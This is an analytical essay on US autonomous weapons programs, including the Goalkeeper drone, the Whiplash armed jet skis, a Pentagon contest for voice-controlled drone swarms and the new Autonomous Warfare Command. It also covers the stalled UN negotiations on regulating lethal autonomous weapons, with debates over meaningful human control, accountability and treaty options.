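Manson's book describes two secret weapons, Goalkeeper and Whiplash, though the Pentagon no longer uses those names publicly. Goalkeeper is an aerial drone that launches from the side of a ship. Its developers, including the Office of Naval Research, first meant it to defend the ship, then tried to make it attack enemy targets. Whiplash is a program to fit jet skis with weapons and autonomous software. The United States makes many jet skis, although it can't match China's shipbuilding capacity.

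The CIA helped take the Goalkeeper drone to the region around Ukraine. The US also tried out a rudimentary version of Whiplash on the Black Sea. One jet ski washed up on the Turkish coast, and some people in the Pentagon worried that it would expose the program.

Manson writes that these weapons could choose and kill targets on their own, but she told Bateman that Whiplash and Goalkeeper "aren't quite there". Both statements can be true if the weapons have the software to attempt this but don't yet do it well. Readers who see only the first statement could easily overestimate the weapons.

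In the most alarming test Manson describes, a towboat was pulling an autonomous boat out to sea for a trial when the autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode. It turned, tipped the towboat's captain into the water and headed toward him as he struggled near the rope. The testers stopped the trial and introduced new safety procedures. Manson acknowledges that tests are meant to find such faults, but this one endangered someone on the boat's own side before the boat had been used to look for an enemy.

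Officials told Manson that they would tolerate more errors at sea than in a city, because a weapon that misses at sea hits water. In the scenario she relayed to Bateman, the military would declare a section of sea a war zone, give commercial ships time to leave, and treat whatever remained as hostile. An algorithm would then only need to detect that something was there, not identify which ship it was.

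This would make the technical problem much easier, but only if civilian ships had enough warning. Manson says in the same interview that China could use a military exercise around Taiwan as cover for a real invasion, and that the United States would struggle to tell the difference. Civilian ships might then get little notice. The US would also have to keep its own vessels out of the zone or train the algorithms to recognize them.

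### The voice-controlled swarm

Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest in January 2026 for software that turns spoken commands into digital instructions for a drone swarm. The six-month contest was to have five phases, starting with software and moving on to live tests. In later phases, the drones were to share information about targets, and the last phase would run from "launch to termination". A defense official indicated that the swarms would be for offensive use.

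Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI were among the few the Pentagon selected for its drone swarm contest, and Manson's sources expected them to work on the whole project. Musk had signed an open letter in 2015 warning against autonomous weapons. Palantir is also taking part. The Pentagon did not select Anthropic's bid. It selected Google, which withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

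OpenAI supported a successful bid by another company, Applied Intuition. According to the bid document, OpenAI's technology would only convert commanders' instructions into digital ones. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Some defense officials wanted the same limit for everyone. They told Manson that generative AI should translate instructions but not control the drones' behavior. Several worried about it turning speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

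How much protection this limit provides depends on the order. Manson's example, "Move left", leaves little to interpret, but an order to attack the ships in a harbor requires deciding which ships the commander meant. If the language model makes that decision, it is helping to select targets even though its job is only to translate. The six-month contest ended in the summer, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a result.

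### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, Kraus notes. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each military service will also set up its own component.

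*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of November 30 that sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to reach initial operational capability. The command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which is close to the argument for Replicator. Owen West, who leads the effort, is on leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, one of the two offices that launched the swarm contest.

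A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The memo requires West's team to confer with lawmakers by December 31 about the powers it wants, and states that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

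## The international dispute over banning autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Whatever the Autonomous Warfare Command buys will have to comply with the general laws of war and with Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A chapter of Manson's book covers the long attempt to agree on stricter rules. According to Kraus's summary, it describes the political resistance to these weapons and the lack of serious results at the United Nations, where more than a decade of effort had not produced even an agreed definition of autonomy.

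The history of the talks supports Manson. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty with 128 member countries. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the members then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A round in December 2021 ended without a deal. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). One campaigner expected countries that supported a treaty, such as Austria and New Zealand, to start negotiations outside the UN. Five years later, Austria and New Zealand were still asking for negotiations within the UN.

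Manson's point about definitions is partly out of date. In September 2026, after her book appeared, the expert group agreed by consensus on a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The American delegate said this had "long eluded us", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week. The text describes a class of weapons and does not define autonomy in general. Italy's delegate called it broad enough to refine in later negotiations. But even with this text, governments couldn't agree in November to negotiate binding rules, so the missing definition was probably never the main obstacle.

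### The case for a ban

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and campaigners such as Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons, mainly on moral grounds. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told UN News (2025) that Guterres finds it "morally repugnant" for a machine with fully delegated power to decide to take a human life. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made a similar argument in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) and said better technology can't fix the problem.

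If they are right, accuracy is irrelevant. The Maven team member's claim that a machine can't be worse than a human would not answer their objection, even if tests proved him correct. But the premise will not persuade people who care mainly about how many civilians die, because they will want to see error rates first.

Campaigners also worry that the weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. This is a good reason to act soon, though a treaty would restrain such groups only indirectly, by limiting what governments make and sell.

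The proposed ban is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice", and systems that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would probably remain legal. The Pentagon also distinguishes between people and equipment as targets, but it does so to decide which weapons need senior review. The words "in practice" could extend the ban to weapons such as Goalkeeper, an American aerial drone meant to attack ships, because most ships have crews.

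### Meaningful human control

Other campaigners and some governments would rather regulate how people use weapons than prohibit a class of them. Their standard, "meaningful human control", comes from the campaign group Article 36. Cullen dates the proposal to 2016, although the group was already using the phrase in 2013. The group's framework calls for transparency, accurate information, opportunities for people to intervene, and accountability. Cullen thinks nobody can define the phrase exhaustively, but under this framework it has to mean more than having a person as a backup for automated targeting.

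The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is easier to satisfy than one that requires opportunities to intervene. On Horowitz's reading, the air-to-air missile in his example meets the Pentagon's standard. It would have trouble meeting the other because nobody can override it after launch.

A requirement for meaningful human control could also apply to software that the directive doesn't cover. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect the officer who kept accepting Maven's detections, because that officer is a human in the loop. The requirement might, because the officer would need to have the information and time to reject them.

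Cullen notes that Manson doesn't discuss meaningful human control extensively. This is a gap in the book, because much of her best evidence concerns software that shrinks the human role without removing it, which is the situation the idea addresses best. She came closer to it when she asked for figures on how quickly people decide and how much they check, which would be a reasonable first measure of whether their control is meaningful.

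In Geneva, diplomats have been working toward a compromise between the two standards. In 2025 they were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). The September 2026 report kept both terms, affirming that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists this among the report's positive elements. But the wording may not constrain anyone much. Italy's delegate said people could exercise this judgment and control "directly or indirectly", and Russia's said each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. On those terms, most governments could claim they already comply.

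### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules. They argue that the laws of war, including the ban on attacking civilians, already apply to every weapon. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm. The United States has cited precision as a possible benefit. India, which also wants more time for deliberation, warned against stigmatizing new technology. Cullen reports that some of the people Manson quotes also consider existing law adequate, and a few believe AI targeting already complies with it.

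They are clearly right that the law applies, but how it applies is less clear. Cullen points out that countries accept the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets but dispute who counts as a civilian and how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack. The American delegate conceded some of this in September, saying the group still had to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The US wants states to work on these questions by voluntarily sharing information about their own practice, partly because the technology changes so fast. Both sides therefore agree that the law needs explaining but disagree about whether the explanation should be binding.

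The September report is non-binding, but Human Rights Watch says the US and Russia were among the states that insisted on weakening its widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not say which country asked for which cut. Reliability and traceability are among the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI, so if the US wanted those words removed, it presumably objected to accepting them internationally, not to the ideas.

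### Responsibility for a target that software chose

Suppose software marks a building as hostile, and a soldier who has a few seconds to decide and cannot see the underlying intelligence fires on it and kills civilians. The soldier's country is responsible, but Cullen left open which individual is responsible if the soldier had no way to challenge the software.

Hinds says the commander is responsible and has to make sure that any use of force is lawful. "You cannot hold a machine accountable", she told NPR.

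This is the right starting point, but it may not produce a conviction. War crimes generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and a commander who relied on software that had passed its tests might have had no reason to expect the error. The officials who approved the software and the engineers who chose its settings each had a smaller part in the decision, and perhaps acted reasonably. Civilians could die in an unlawful attack for which no individual is guilty.

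Defenders of existing law can reply that this already happens when a conventional missile malfunctions, and nobody proposes banning missiles for that reason. The reply works for rare faults in weapons that people otherwise understand. It is weaker when nobody could predict what the weapon would target, as with the drone swarm in Tan's example after the tanks have scattered. In that case, the commander's mistake would be launching the swarm. Türk's proposed ban on unpredictable systems would help because prosecutors could focus on the decision to use the weapon instead of reconstructing why it attacked a particular target.

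Better records, such as Maven's data tags, would also help, so it matters that "traceability" was dropped from the September report. France's delegate listed how to implement accountability in practice among the subjects that still need work.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

When the convention's members met in Geneva on November 16, most of them wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favor, 70 of them members of the convention. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots puts support for a binding instrument at 130 countries.

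In a UN General Assembly committee, 163 countries voted on October 29 for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained. The instrument could be voluntary, so the vote doesn't show that 163 countries want a treaty.

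These majorities had limited value in Geneva because the convention works by consensus, which lets any member block a decision. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed finishing a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed 2028. The United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, NPR reported. Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda.

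*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared in the draft as an alternative to "negotiate". The treaty's supporters then made a series of concessions and gave up their demand that the result be a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both were gone. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and left its legal force undecided.

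Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, and the key sessions were closed. But *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, also describes hours of argument over a few words and an outcome weakened by Russia's opposition. Løvold blames both the US and Russia in his headline, but his details of the final night are mostly about Russia. The US didn't get everything it wanted either, since the deadline is two years away instead of five and a binding agreement remains possible.

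Guterres has missed his target by either account of it. *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* (Wolf, 2025) described it as a 2026 deadline for a legally binding solution, while *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations. He leaves office at the end of the year. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. Experts now have a deadline for producing a text, but the US or Russia can still veto a binding version.

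### The landmine precedent

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating one outside the convention. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider this. Wareham's favorite comparison is the campaign against landmines, which won a treaty in 1997 that about three-quarters of countries have joined. Governments negotiated that treaty outside the convention after talks inside it produced weaker rules on mines.

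Cullen thinks recent events have undermined the comparison. Ukraine and five other European states that border Russia have withdrawn from the landmine treaty or said they intend to, because Russia never joined and has used mines in Ukraine.

Campaigners can fairly answer that the great majority of the landmine treaty's members have stayed, and that a treaty may have prevented a lot of harm even if some countries later leave. This defense is less reassuring for a ban on autonomous weapons, because the countries that left the landmine treaty faced an enemy that had never accepted it, and they would face the same enemy again. Ukraine would have a particularly strong reason to stay out, because its drones have to cope with Russian jamming.

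Compliance would also be harder to check than under a ban on mines. A government can destroy its mines in front of witnesses, but a drone with an autonomous mode can look identical to one without it. Countries would need to trust what their neighbors say about their software, or agree to inspections that militaries would probably oppose.

A treaty without the United States would not restrict Goalkeeper or Whiplash, although it might make allies reluctant to host them. Even some governments that want negotiations are wary of holding them outside the convention. South Africa asked in September for a clear mandate to negotiate, but warned that moving the talks could deepen divisions.
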